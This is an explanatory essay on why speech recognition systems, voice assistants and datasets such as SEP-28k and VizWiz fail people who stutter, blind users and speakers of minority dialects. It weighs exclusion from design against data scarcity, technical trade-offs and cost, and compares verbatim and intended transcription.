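# Why AI systems fail diverse users who are left out of design and testing

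## Who is left out of AI development, and why that is said to cause failures

AI systems often work worse for people who had no part in building or testing them, such as speakers of minority dialects, people who stutter, and blind or deaf people. Many researchers in accessibility and design think this absence causes the failures, because developers have to guess at lives unlike their own, and when they guess wrong, nobody on the team knows enough to object. This explanation is plausible but harder to prove than it looks. The groups missing from development are often small, so there is also less data about them and less money in serving them, which could also cause the failures.

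Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa can cut off people who stutter, who make up about 1% of the population. People who stutter may repeat sounds, stretch them out, or "block", when speech stops for a moment, sometimes silently. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter, and 25 said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One wrote of a smart speaker: "It assumes the slightest pause means the person is done speaking." The researchers, who worked at Apple, also ran commands from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters through an end-of-speech detector, the component that estimates when a speaker has finished. At a setting that cut off 3% of commands from the general population, the detector cut off an average of 23.8% of theirs.

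### The stages of development

A fault like this can enter at several stages of development. Developers first define the task. For a voice assistant, this might be to answer a command as soon as the speaker has finished, which already discourages waiting. They then collect data, in this case recordings of people talking, and annotators label it by writing down the words and marking where the speech ends. Training adjusts the software until its output is close to the labels. Developers may also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Testing comes next, often on a benchmark, a fixed dataset and score used to compare systems. Someone also designs the interface, which determines what a person can see, press or say. The last stage is deployment, when the system is released to the public.

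Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress that the people in the training and test data may not match the people who use the finished product. The match is poor for end-of-speech detectors. Lea and colleagues write that developers largely optimise these detectors on people who do not stutter and tune them to respond as fast as possible. The problem therefore starts with the task and the data, and a test on the general population would not reveal it. Some phones avoid the problem by letting a person hold down a button while talking and release it when finished, so the software does not have to detect the end of speech. All 27 survey participants with such a device rated the button useful or better.

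Suresh and Guttag's life cycle begins with data collection. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start earlier, with who sets a system's goals and who decides what counts as a correct label. In their view, disabled people mostly supply training data or comment on finished work, and have little influence over the core decisions.

### Counting errors in speech recognition

Much of the evidence concerns automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. Researchers usually score it by word error rate:

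WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "Please call the pharmacy and ask about my new prescription", which is ten words, and the software returns "Please please call the farm and ask about my prescription". It wrote "farm" instead of "pharmacy" (S = 1), dropped "new" (D = 1) and added a second "please" (I = 1), so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many words the software can insert.

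WER gives every word equal weight, even though losing "farm" ruins the request here and losing "new" probably does no harm. It also doesn't separate other errors from hallucination, which is output with no basis in the input, such as a sentence nobody spoke. People who stutter can run into quite different faults. Tang and colleagues note that those who often repeat sounds or words may see more hallucination in their captions, while those who often block may find that voice assistants keep cutting them off.

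### Who is missing, and what they know

People outside a development team know different things, depending on how the system reaches them. A common reference point is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Appendix A* to the framework separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who need not interact with the system at all, and gives domain experts a role of their own. (The framework's wording may change: in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion.)

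End-users, who operate the system or rely directly on its output, know what happens in practice, including effects that usage logs don't record. The smart-speaker owner in the Apple survey explained that interruptions made them feel they had to rush, and that rushing made their stutter worse. The detector's errors were therefore helping to produce the speech it handled badly. Tang and colleagues give another example, from navigation aids for blind people. Many of these aids treat the widest open space as the best path, but blind pedestrians often use the objects along a route to work out where they are. The empty path can therefore be worse for them, which a sighted designer is unlikely to realize.

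A subject-matter expert, such as a nurse or a speech-language pathologist, has working knowledge of the field where the system operates. In the Apple study, a speech-language pathologist examined the extra words in bad transcripts and found that many came from repeated syllables. When a speaker said the first syllable of "become" twice before saying the whole word, for example, the software transcribed each attempt as a separate word. An engineer could count the extra words without knowing why they were there. This expertise has limits, though. Clinicians differ when they measure stuttering, as Tang and colleagues point out, partly because a speaker can hide a stutter by swapping a difficult word for an easier one.

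People who never use a system can also be left out of its development. In 2020 an algorithm determined the A-level grades of students in the United Kingdom. The user was Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, and the students were what the non-profit Partnership on AI calls "impacted non-users". They belong to the affected group, which includes everyone whose life a system changes, whether or not they use it. Students know things about their school year, such as an illness or a change of teacher, that a regulator's data may not include. Developers can easily overlook them by studying only users.

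### The argument from exclusion

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers design for a default user, a person whom they assume, often without saying so, when they make design choices.
2. Only the people who live with a need, or work in a setting, hold some of the knowledge about it.
3. When those people are absent, faulty assumptions enter the system and nobody notices them.
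4. So the failures fall mainly on the absent groups.

In *Design Practices* (2020), a chapter of the book *Design Justice*, Sasha Costanza-Chock writes that designers tend to imagine a default user like themselves. In the United States, this usually means someone white, male, able-bodied and college-educated, with broadband and a smartphone. Hiring a more diverse team does not solve the problem, since Costanza-Chock cites research in which even diverse teams defaulted to the dominant group unless someone specified who the user was. This leads to a "spiral of exclusion" in which people avoid a product that works badly for them, so they are missing when the company studies its users, and the next version isn't designed for them either.

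The Apple survey offers only weak evidence of this spiral. About 32% of the participants who were familiar with voice assistants used one daily, compared with an estimated 57% of the US population. If poor recognition were driving people away, those with severe stutters would probably use the assistants least. Lea and colleagues found no significant link between severity and frequency of use, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. Some participants would rather type however good the recognition gets, because speaking takes physical effort.

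The claim about knowledge has a weaker form, that designers can learn what users know but only with effort, and a stronger form, that they cannot learn it at all. Eric von Hippel, a management professor at MIT whose work Costanza-Chock draws on, argued that users know their own needs better than manufacturers do and that passing this knowledge on takes time and effort. Costanza-Chock adds that passing it on is harder when designer and user have very different social positions. These arguments support only the weaker form, which the voice assistant case also seems to fit. Apple's researchers learned through a survey that 44 of the 57 participants with some experience of interruptions attributed them to a pause or block in their speech, and a curious engineer could also have found this in a few dozen recordings.

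The best evidence for the stronger form is the failure of substitutes for involving the people affected. In "disability simulation", a non-disabled person spends time in a wheelchair to understand what wheelchair users need. *Design Practices* cites a meta-analysis that discredits the method, partly because newcomers lack the skills that disabled people have built up, and so overestimate what disabled people have lost. Annotation also offers some support. Tang and colleagues report that when people who stutter reviewed a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech, they disagreed with the existing labels in more than 25% of the clips and drew on cues, such as breathing, that other annotators had tended to overlook. This suggests that the two groups were listening for different things, though the disagreement alone does not show which group was right.

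The claim that faults go unnoticed is probably the safest part of the argument, since a test can show only what happens to the people in it. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, describes how disparities go unnoticed when the benchmark does not represent the intended users. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which presents a system that turns stuttered speech into fluent speech, attributes recognition failures to design and testing that relied mainly on fluent speakers.

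Being left out of development did not by itself cause failure in the Apple recordings, though. The 25 people with mild stutters had an average WER of 4.8%, about the same as the general population, while the 22 people with severe stutters had 49.2%. There is no reason to think that people with mild stutters had any more say in how the software was developed. Being left out seems to cause failure when the person also differs a lot from the default user in a way that matters to the task.

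Part of the argument comes from user-centred design, in which developers study real users and their tasks, then test and revise with users throughout. Costanza-Chock argues that where inequality has already narrowed the set of people who use a product, studying its real users keeps that set narrow. The international standard on usability has a similar problem. As quoted in *Embedding equality, diversity and inclusion in usability testing* (Rutter, Zamani and colleagues, 2024), it defines usability as the extent to which "specified users" can achieve "specified goals", so whether a product counts as usable depends on who specifies those users and goals.

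The disability movement contributed the slogan "Nothing about us without us", which David Werner used in 1998 as the title of a book on developing technology with disabled people. The slogan is a demand about power. Someone could accept it because people have a right to a say in what shapes their lives, and still doubt that including them makes software more accurate. Advocates often treat the moral claim and the practical one as the same. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* reports a "strong consensus" that including diverse people improves quality and reduces harm, but it cites only a book on Google's product inclusion team, an Intel blog post and a conference workshop, which are thin support for a causal claim.

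### Rival explanations

Scarce data can cause some of these failures, but adding more does not always fix them. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample can leave a model less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the sample contains few examples of it. People who stutter make up about 1%. More data sometimes helps without any change in who develops the system. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles; she adds more pictures of women and the gap shrinks. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates job candidates, but it fails because the labels are human ratings that already undervalue women. Even a small amount of data can sometimes help considerably. Using recordings from only 50 people who stutter, Lea and colleagues adjusted a few settings and roughly halved the word error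 rate for a separate group, from 25.4% to 12.4%.

Some problems are also harder to solve. Any system that replies to speech has to guess whether a silence is a pause or the end of a turn. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, found that an agent with a fixed waiting time must wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses within turns. A fine-tuned model shortened that delay by only about a tenth of a second. The Apple researchers met the same trade-off between interruptions and delay. Their smallest adjustment brought the cut-off rate below 5% but added 1.2 seconds to the median wait. Even so, somebody chose a balance that suited fluent speakers.

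Better engineering may remove the trade-off. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the company's earlier voice mode relied on silence and could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn. Its replacement can listen and speak at the same time and, according to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, has no separate turn detector. OpenAI says the new mode waits when someone stops to think. If it also waits when people who stutter block on a word, a general technical advance will have fixed a fault that others attribute to exclusion. OpenAI's launch results cover interruptions and turn-taking in general but include no figures for people who stutter.

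Money is the remaining alternative explanation for these failures. Costanza-Chock sympathizes with the excluded but concedes that even a design team that perfectly mirrored its users would face pressure to build for the most profitable group. Testing budgets also discourage diverse recruitment, which Rutter and colleagues describe as resource-intensive. They cite a widely accepted rule that three to five participants will find most usability problems. If five people are drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them stutters is about 5%.

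These explanations are difficult to separate from exclusion, because each can be either its cause or its consequence. A company may have few recordings of people who stutter because it never invited any, and it may not have invited any because recruitment costs money. *Testing voice recognition tech findings*, from the British stammering charity STAMMA, describes a small trial in which Cortana, Siri and Google Assistant often cut off recordings of people who stammer, and asks companies either to allow more time or to include people who stammer in development. A company can allow more time simply by deciding to, so it matters whether the developers knew about the problem. If they knew and preferred the faster reply, a colleague who stutters would have told them nothing new, and might have changed the product only by having the authority to insist. That colleague's presence could have been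 enough if nobody knew. The clearest evidence on whether exclusion itself causes failures would come from projects where the data, technology and budget stayed the same and only the people involved changed.

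## Deciding what counts as a correct output

Word error rate compares a system's output with a single correct transcript, but people can reasonably write down a stuttered sentence in two ways. Verbatim transcription keeps every repetition, filler and broken-off sound. Intended transcription leaves these out and keeps what the speaker meant to say. Developers have to pick one as the label and train the software to produce it, and the other then counts as a mistake in testing.

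### One sentence, two scores

Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, transcribed a large set of podcast clips both verbatim and as the speaker intended. For one clip, the verbatim transcript is "when when are you guys getting" (six words) and the intended transcript is "when are you guys getting" (five words). The table shows how three made-up outputs would score against each transcript.

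| System output | Error rate against verbatim | Error rate against intended |
|---|---|---|
| when are you guys getting | 1 deletion, 17% | 0% |
| when when are you guys getting | 0% | 1 insertion, 20% |
| when are you guys getting it | 1 deletion and 1 insertion, 33% | 1 insertion, 20% |

The second output transcribes the speech exactly, but it scores no better against the intended transcript than the third, which contains a word nobody said. A developer who tested only against intended transcripts would have no reason to prefer the second output to the third.

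The choice between intended and verbatim transcripts also affects training. A model learns to drop repetitions if it is trained on intended transcripts and to keep them if it is trained on verbatim ones. Developers can make this choice without noticing, for instance by deleting every "um" and repeated word when they clean their data. A model trained on the cleaned data will probably suit someone dictating a text message, but a speech-language pathologist won't be able to use its transcripts to count how often a client repeats words.

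### What researchers build and what users want

In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) sorted 228 papers on stuttered-speech technology, published between 2010 and October 2025, by task. About 59% of the speech recognition papers dealt with intended transcription, usually without saying so. In about 7%, the reviewers could not tell which kind of transcript the researchers wanted. Intended transcription is common partly because collections of real stuttered speech often include only one transcript, typically the intended one.

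Of the 228 papers, 170 are about identifying stutters, for example by deciding whether a recording contains a block or how severe the stuttering is. Researchers usually do this with clips of three to five seconds, already cut from longer recordings. The software labels the whole clip and does not mark where the stutter begins or ends. Toyin and colleagues found 72 papers with "detection" in the title, and only 6 of them identified when the stutters occurred.

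The team surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, and the two groups wanted different kinds of transcripts. People who stutter generally rated intended transcription as more useful because they wanted help with communicating. Pathologists preferred verbatim transcription for assessment, records and planning therapy, and most were neutral about intended transcription.

People who stutter and pathologists agreed about identifying stutters, and both gave slightly higher ratings to a tool that shows when and where someone stutters than to one that shows only whether they do. Among those with a clear preference, about 65% of the people who stutter and 80% of the pathologists chose the more detailed tool. Many people who stutter wanted to know which words and moments gave them trouble, while pathologists wanted to follow a client's severity over time and spend less time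 on transcription. The mismatch with the research is real but probably smaller than the count of 6 papers suggests, because running a clip classifier along a whole recording shows when the stutters happened to within a few seconds.

Fewer than 20% of the papers report collaborating with people who stutter, pathologists or other stakeholders. Most of this collaboration was in preparing data (24 papers), and only 7 papers involved stakeholders in evaluation. Toyin and colleagues argue that many of the gaps arise because researchers leave these people out when defining the problem. That may be right, but Toyin and colleagues do not check whether the papers with collaborators chose more useful tasks than the papers without.

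The survey is also a fairly weak guide to what people who stutter want in general. Two pathologists helped write both questionnaires and recruited through their own professional networks and local communities, which may have favoured people interested in therapy. Most respondents who stutter rated their stuttering as mild to moderate, so the survey is less informative about the people for whom speech recognition works worst. About 42% used no voice-based AI and were rating tools they had only read about.

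### How far annotators agree

Much of the research on identifying stutters depends on a dataset called SEP-28k. A team at Apple (Lea, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) built it from 28,177 three-second clips from podcasts, most of them featuring people who stutter. At least three annotators listened to each clip and marked whether it contained a block, a prolongation (a stretched sound), a sound repetition, a word repetition or an interjection such as "um". The annotators had studied written descriptions and audio examples, but they were not clinicians.

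The team measured how well the annotators agreed with a coefficient called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of judgments on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if they marked clips at random at the same overall rate. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.62 for word repetitions, 0.57 for interjections, 0.40 for sound repetitions, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for prolongations.

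A kappa of 0.11 is very low, although two annotators with that score can still agree on most clips. Suppose each annotator marks a prolongation in 20% of clips. If both marked at random, they would agree on 68% of the clips (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), mainly because both would leave most of them unmarked. With a kappa of 0.11, they would agree on only about 72%. When one annotator hears a prolongation, the other would have about a 29% chance of hearing one in the same clip, compared with 20% at random. With the kappa for word repetitions, that chance would be about 70%.

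Silent blocks are hard to judge from sound alone. Clinicians often watch for a person gasping for air, which a podcast listener cannot see. The Apple team therefore warned that results based on the block labels are "more speculative".

Researchers still use these labels. *Multilingual Stutter Event Detection for English, German, and Mandarin Speech* (2026) combines SEP-28k with three other datasets. *Predicting Upcoming Stuttering Events from Three-Second Audio* (2026) describes a model that takes one clip and predicts whether the next will contain a stutter. It counts a clip as containing a stutter if annotators marked a block, a sound repetition or a prolongation, the types they agreed on least. Leaving out "um" and repeated words is sensible, since fluent speakers produce them too, but the model can still only learn to predict what the annotators would have marked.

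A test on the same dataset will not expose this problem, because the test labels came from the same annotation process as the training labels. A model can score well by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The Apple team measured its improved model by F1, which combines the share of the annotators' marked clips that the model finds with the share of the model's own marks that match theirs. The model scored 68.5 out of 100 on prolongations and 60.4 on word repetitions, even though the annotators agreed far more about word repetitions.

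### Blind people's photographs

Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful and well trained. VizWiz is a dataset of photographs that blind people took with their phones, each with a spoken question such as "What type of soup is this?" For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) paid ten crowd workers per question to answer about 31,000 questions, seeking answers that represented "common sense from sighted people".

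In *CrowdVerge*, Gurari and Grauman (2017) found that all ten workers gave the same answer to only 9% of an earlier sample of 1,499 of these questions. For sighted people's questions about photographs, the figure was between 22% and 54%, depending on the type of answer. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because answers counted as the same only if they matched word for word after some tidying. Agreement was higher by a looser standard, with at least four of the ten workers giving the most popular answer to about 73% of the questions in the full dataset.

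In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers to explain why other workers had answered the same question about an image differently, using questions from both blind and sighted people. The most common reason was ambiguity, which applied to about 81% of the questions with differing answers. Answers also varied in their level of detail or used different words for the same thing. Careless answers accounted for about 1%. Poor image quality contributed to the differences in 23.8% of blind people's questions, compared with 2.6% of sighted people's.

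When a blind person photographs a shop and asks "What is this?", a sighted worker may correctly answer "store" or "shopping cart". Only the person who asked knows which answer they need, but they cannot see the picture, so neither of them can supply the right label alone. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) describes how another team addressed this problem by surveying blind people about the information they wanted and then re-annotating part of the VizWiz dataset to include it.

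Tang, Li and Wu also cite the VizWiz paper for "over 40% disagreement" between crowd workers and in-house experts about privacy or quality problems in the photographs. The paper does not support that figure. Its experts reviewed only the photographs that the crowd workers had let through, so its counts don't show how often the two groups disagreed. The paper has better evidence of disagreement among the experts. When three of them reviewed the same 1,000 questions for privacy and safety, they flagged 64 for removal, including 44 that only one of the three had flagged.

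### Changing the annotators

SEP-28k allows something close to a controlled comparison, because people who stutter later relabelled some of the same recordings. Charan Sridhar and Shaomei Wu both stutter. Sridhar listened to 2,621 of the clips, transcribed each one both ways and changed the labels on 653, about a quarter.

Sridhar and Wu had favoured clips on which the original annotators agreed unanimously about the type of stutter, except for prolongations, which had too few such clips. The corrections were therefore made to clips that should have been more reliable than the rest of the dataset. Kappa measures only whether annotators are consistent with each other, and they will also be consistent when they share a misconception.

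Tang, Li and Wu compared the two sets of labels and found that Sridhar had marked fewer prolongations and blocks than the original annotators. In 288 clips the original annotators had marked a prolongation and Sridhar had not, while the reverse was true in 35. For blocks the numbers were 251 and 67, and for sound repetitions they were nearly even, at 119 and 110. The original annotators had often mistaken ordinary hesitation for stuttering. A long "ummm", for example, can be a prolongation or just a pause to think. Sridhar listened for a strained voice or a change of tempo, and thought the original labels "just kind of followed a rigid playbook".

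This is good evidence that changing the annotators changes what a model will treat as correct. It's weaker evidence that experience of stuttering made the difference. Sridhar transcribed every clip, which takes closer listening than ticking boxes, and no fluent researcher did the same work for comparison. He also relabelled the clips alone, so there is no kappa for the new labels. Neither study trained one detector on the old labels and another on the new ones to find out which would serve people who stutter better.

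### Whisper against both transcripts

Sridhar and Wu then used the clips to test two versions of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, large-v2 (December 2022) and large-v3 (November 2023). Both are old now, but the comparison shows how much the measured effect of an upgrade can depend on which transcript is treated as correct.

| | Whisper v2 | Whisper v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, fluent clips | 23.4% | 23.0% |
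| Word error rate, stuttered clips, verbatim | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| Word error rate, stuttered clips, intended | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Hallucination, fluent clips | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Hallucination, stuttered clips | 14% | 2.9% |
| Hallucination, clips with sound repetitions | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Error rates were high even for fluent speech, probably because three-second clips give the model little context. Stuttered clips still had nearly twice the error rate of fluent ones, and sound repetitions were the hardest type of stutter.

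Sound repetitions also produced the most hallucinations. Some were stock phrases such as "Thank you", which v2 often added. Others were insulting, such as the string of "oink"s that v3 returned when a speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth". Hallucinations were much less frequent in v3 than in v2, and for prolongations the rate fell from 15.4% to about 1.5%.

That improvement may be slightly overstated because the researchers' method could miss hallucinations of one or two words, and v3's were often that short. Using a method adapted from work on people with aphasia, they ran each clip through the model twice and flagged it if the two outputs differed greatly or if the first contained more than four extra words. Sridhar then checked the flagged transcripts by hand.

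The word error rate of v3 was about seven percentage points lower than v2's when measured against the intended transcripts, but only two points lower against the verbatim ones. The newer version cleaned up speech more often. When a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", v2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and v3 wrote "so just". Word repetitions were the only type of stutter for which v3 was worse than v2 at verbatim transcription.

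Sridhar and Wu call this a regression and say it limits people's ability to represent their own speech. Most respondents who stutter in Toyin and colleagues' survey would presumably have welcomed the cleaner transcript. The four speakers Tang, Li and Wu interviewed wanted different transcripts on different occasions, which helps to explain the difference. They cared about getting the content across in voice commands and text messages, but saw more value in a verbatim record when talking with people who didn't know about their stutter. One of them, Tatianna Vassilopoulos, wished she had an accurate record of a job interview in which her stutter was taken for incompetence, so that she could defend herself.

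So the choice of transcript depends on the purpose as well as on who is asking, and a company that supplies only one kind makes that choice for everyone. Both kinds can come from the same annotation. In Tang, Li and Wu's guidelines, an annotator puts the extra "when" in brackets and adds a code for a word repetition. Deleting the codes and everything in brackets leaves the intended transcript, while deleting only the codes and the brackets themselves leaves the verbatim one.

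### When people who stutter disagree

Tang, Li and Wu developed these guidelines with people who stutter, in three phases. They first compared the two sets of SEP-28k labels and interviewed two AI professionals who stutter, Sridhar and Rong Gong. Gong co-created the StammerTalk dataset of stuttered Mandarin. Both interviewees then joined workshops in which participants annotated recordings, compared the results and revised the guidelines. Two speech-language pathologists, one of whom stutters, tested the revised guidelines. Finally, the four speakers reviewed annotations of their own speech.

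The participants often drew on what stuttering feels like. In one recording, a speaker seemed to repeat "how" and then stretch the "h". Sridhar labelled it a block because he thought the speaker was stuck and was deliberately trying the word again. He compared a block to a jammed door you have to bump repeatedly, and a prolongation to a heavy door that opens slowly. The guidelines include this distinction as a hint about airflow, which is continuous in a prolongation and choppy in a block.

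But people who stutter also disagreed with one another. Sridhar heard a brief block in the middle of a repeated "s" that Wu could not hear, even after they replayed the recording. They also disagreed about what to listen for. Sridhar relied on breathing, while Jia Bin, the pathologist who stutters, advised against giving it much weight because people use breathing to avoid stuttering. Wu replied that someone avoiding a stutter may still be stuttering. Gong, who had trained annotators who do not stutter, said they were consistent in "roughly 80% of cases" and thought complete agreement was impossible.

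Speakers' descriptions of their own stutters sometimes contradicted what every listener could hear. Vassilopoulos accepted that one passage sounded like repetitions but said "that's how I sound like when I have a block". Another speaker, Amina Kobenova, was unsure what to call one of her stutters because she had said the first part of the word before getting stuck.

These cases create different problems for "ground truth", the usual name for labels that developers treat as correct. Whether a person said "when" once or twice is a question of fact, even if fast speech makes it hard to count. Vassilopoulos's block may be a fact too, but one that only she knows. If her label is right, a model given only the audio may be unable to learn it unless it has enough of her speech to pick up her pattern. Sridhar heard a brief block that Wu did not, and it is hard to say what further evidence could settle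 their disagreement.

Some labels are conventions. When a speaker repeats a short word such as "add", listeners often cannot tell whether they are hearing the word again or only its first sound, so the guidelines tell annotators to count it as a word repetition unless the sound is very clear. This rule makes the labels more consistent but not more accurate. Even a verbatim transcript depends on such conventions. Annotators must keep every stutter but must not spell out an accent, so if someone says "plaze" for "place", they write "place". The transcripts therefore keep the differences that matter to people who stutter but lose others, such as accent, that might matter to other speakers.

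Some labels are still better than the original SEP-28k ones. The original annotators seem to have repeatedly labelled a thoughtful "ummm" as a stutter, a mistake that someone who knows stuttering well can often recognise. But people who stutter don't all judge speech the same way, so if one person were hired to approve the labels, the model would learn that person's judgment. The co-design study cannot show how much better a larger group would do, because it was qualitative, had only eight participants, and gives no agreement figure to compare with SEP-28k's. It is also not an independent check on Sridhar and Wu's judgment, because they had produced the relabelling that motivated it.

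The usual way to settle disagreements among annotators is a majority vote, which discards the minority's answer and leaves no sign that anyone disagreed. In 2021, the Apple team instead trained its improved SEP-28k model on the level of agreement among the annotators on each clip, so a stutter that only some of them heard could count as uncertain. The model performed moderately better, though its design had changed at the same time. This kind of training preserves disagreement, but when all the annotators make the same error, such as mistaking thinking for stuttering, the model learns that error as certain.

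Tang, Li and Wu chose successive review, in which one person annotates a recording and others with more experience or knowledge check and revise the annotations. The reviewers are a pathologist who does not stutter and one of the four speakers, who does. This should catch some of the shared errors that a vote would miss. It also gives the last reviewer a great deal of power over what the model learns, so the choice of reviewer matters more than in a vote.

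## Training speech recognition on some voices and not others

A speech recognition system learns from recordings labelled with the correct text. How accurately it transcribes other speakers depends largely on whose voices are in those recordings. Engineers also choose several settings by hand, and a bad setting can reduce accuracy as much as missing data can. Working out which of the two caused a failure requires some understanding of how the system turns sound into text.

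### From sound to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for every second of sound. The software cuts the list into overlapping slices, typically about 25 milliseconds long, and measures how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. These measurements are the audio features. Engineers mostly set this step in advance, so unrepresentative data can't do much harm here, but some voices provide less information for the later steps. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) note in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* that Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet, breathy and flat in pitch. Background noise can easily drown out a voice like that.

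An acoustic model then estimates which speech sounds the features represent. It learns from transcribed recordings, so it matches each sound to the way its training speakers produced it. Many people in the American South, and many Black Americans elsewhere, pronounce "pen" like "pin". A model trained on few such speakers will tend to match their "pen" to "pin". A model trained on fluent speech has few examples of syllables that break off and start again, so it will estimate those sounds poorly.

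A language model adds an estimate of how likely a string of words is, usually learned from large amounts of text. This helps the system recognize a lot of unclear speech, because "a pen and paper" is a much likelier phrase than "a pin and paper". But it also works against people whose sentences are rare in the text, such as those who repeat words or use the grammatical patterns of some dialects.

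The decoder puts the two estimates together. In simplified form, it looks for the words W that get the highest score given the audio features X:

score(W) = log P(X | W) + λ log P(W) − c |W|

P(X | W) comes from the acoustic model, P(W) from the language model, and |W| is the number of words. Engineers choose λ, the weight on the language model, and c, a penalty for each word in the output. If someone stutters on "become" and says its first syllable once before the whole word, two candidate transcripts might score as follows (the numbers are made up).

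| Candidate | log P(X given W) | log P(W) | Score with λ = 1, c = 0 | Score with λ = 1.5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be become | −20 | −12 | −32 | −40 |
| become | −26 | −8 | −34 | −39 |

"Be become" fits the sound better because it accounts for the extra syllable, and the system outputs it with the first settings. With the same acoustic model but more weight on the language model and a small penalty for each word, the system outputs "become" instead.

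Many newer recognisers merge these parts into one neural network. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio paired with text (680,000 hours, according to Zheng and colleagues), and it predicts each piece of the transcript from the audio and the words it has already written. It still combines evidence from sound with expectations about language, but it has no separate λ for an engineer to adjust.

A voice assistant also runs an endpoint detector, which cut off so many people in the Apple survey. The detector continuously estimates the chance that the command is over, and the assistant stops listening once that chance passes a threshold. Lea and colleagues explain that Apple's detector relies on cues such as how long the speaker has been silent and how likely the latest word is to end a command. In fluent speech, a long silence usually means that the speaker has finished, so a detector trained on fluent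 speakers will treat a silent block in stuttered speech as the end of the command.

### Testing the parts separately

Researchers can try to find out which part of a recogniser is failing. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) did this for five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its figures are now out of date, but its method is still worth following. The researchers took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Even the most accurate system, Microsoft's, averaged 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The WER was above 0.5, a level at which a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

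Vocabulary did not explain the gap. For both groups, 98% to 99% of the words people used appeared somewhere in each system's output, so the systems were able to produce them. The language models were harder to check because the companies don't release them, so the team used public models such as GPT-2 instead. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a sentence, according to the model. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, which means the Black speakers' sentences were, if anything, easier to predict.

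That average is a little misleading, because a language model can penalise the grammar of a dialect and still look fair overall. One Black speaker said "he a pastor", leaving out the verb as African American English allows, and GPT-2's perplexity for the phrase was 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". Koenecke and colleagues think the average was lower for the Black speakers in the sample at least partly because they used fewer different words.

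The most convincing test avoids this problem by comparing 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Across the five systems, the WER averages about 0.19 for the Black speakers and 0.10 for the white speakers, again a ratio of about two to one. In the formula above, P(W) for the correct transcript is the same for both speakers, so the difference must come from the sound.

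Differences in sound can come from the recording as well as the voice, however. Interviewers in Princeville, North Carolina, where error rates were highest, had recorded on cassette in 2004. Comparing the other two groups of Black speakers is more informative, because both were recorded digitally in 2016. The median error rate was 0.31 in Washington, DC, and 0.20 in Rochester, New York, where speakers used about half as many features of African American English per word. That pattern suggests that pronunciation affected the error rates. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in training. This is reasonable, but they inferred it from the errors and did not examine the companies' training data.

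Region is another complication, because all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by comparing long-term residents of Washington State. They chose four people from each of four groups, including Chicanx speakers (of Mexican descent) and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Everyone read a list of words in the same sentence, "write ___ today". The researchers tested four commercial systems as they were in 2022.

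| WER | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Chicanx | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on every system except IBM's, where they tied for lowest. Differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain this, since everyone read the same words. But each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could shift a group's error rate by several points.

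Scott and colleagues also tried to identify the sounds responsible for the disparity. Some Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but the systems sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught" even when a speaker pronounced them differently. They also confused "pin" with "pen", and wrote "tess" for "test" when a speaker dropped the final "t". On most of the systems, errors coincided with the "cot"/"caught" and "pin"/"pen" vowel patterns more often for African American speakers than for white speakers. The researchers conclude that vowel differences drive the disparity.

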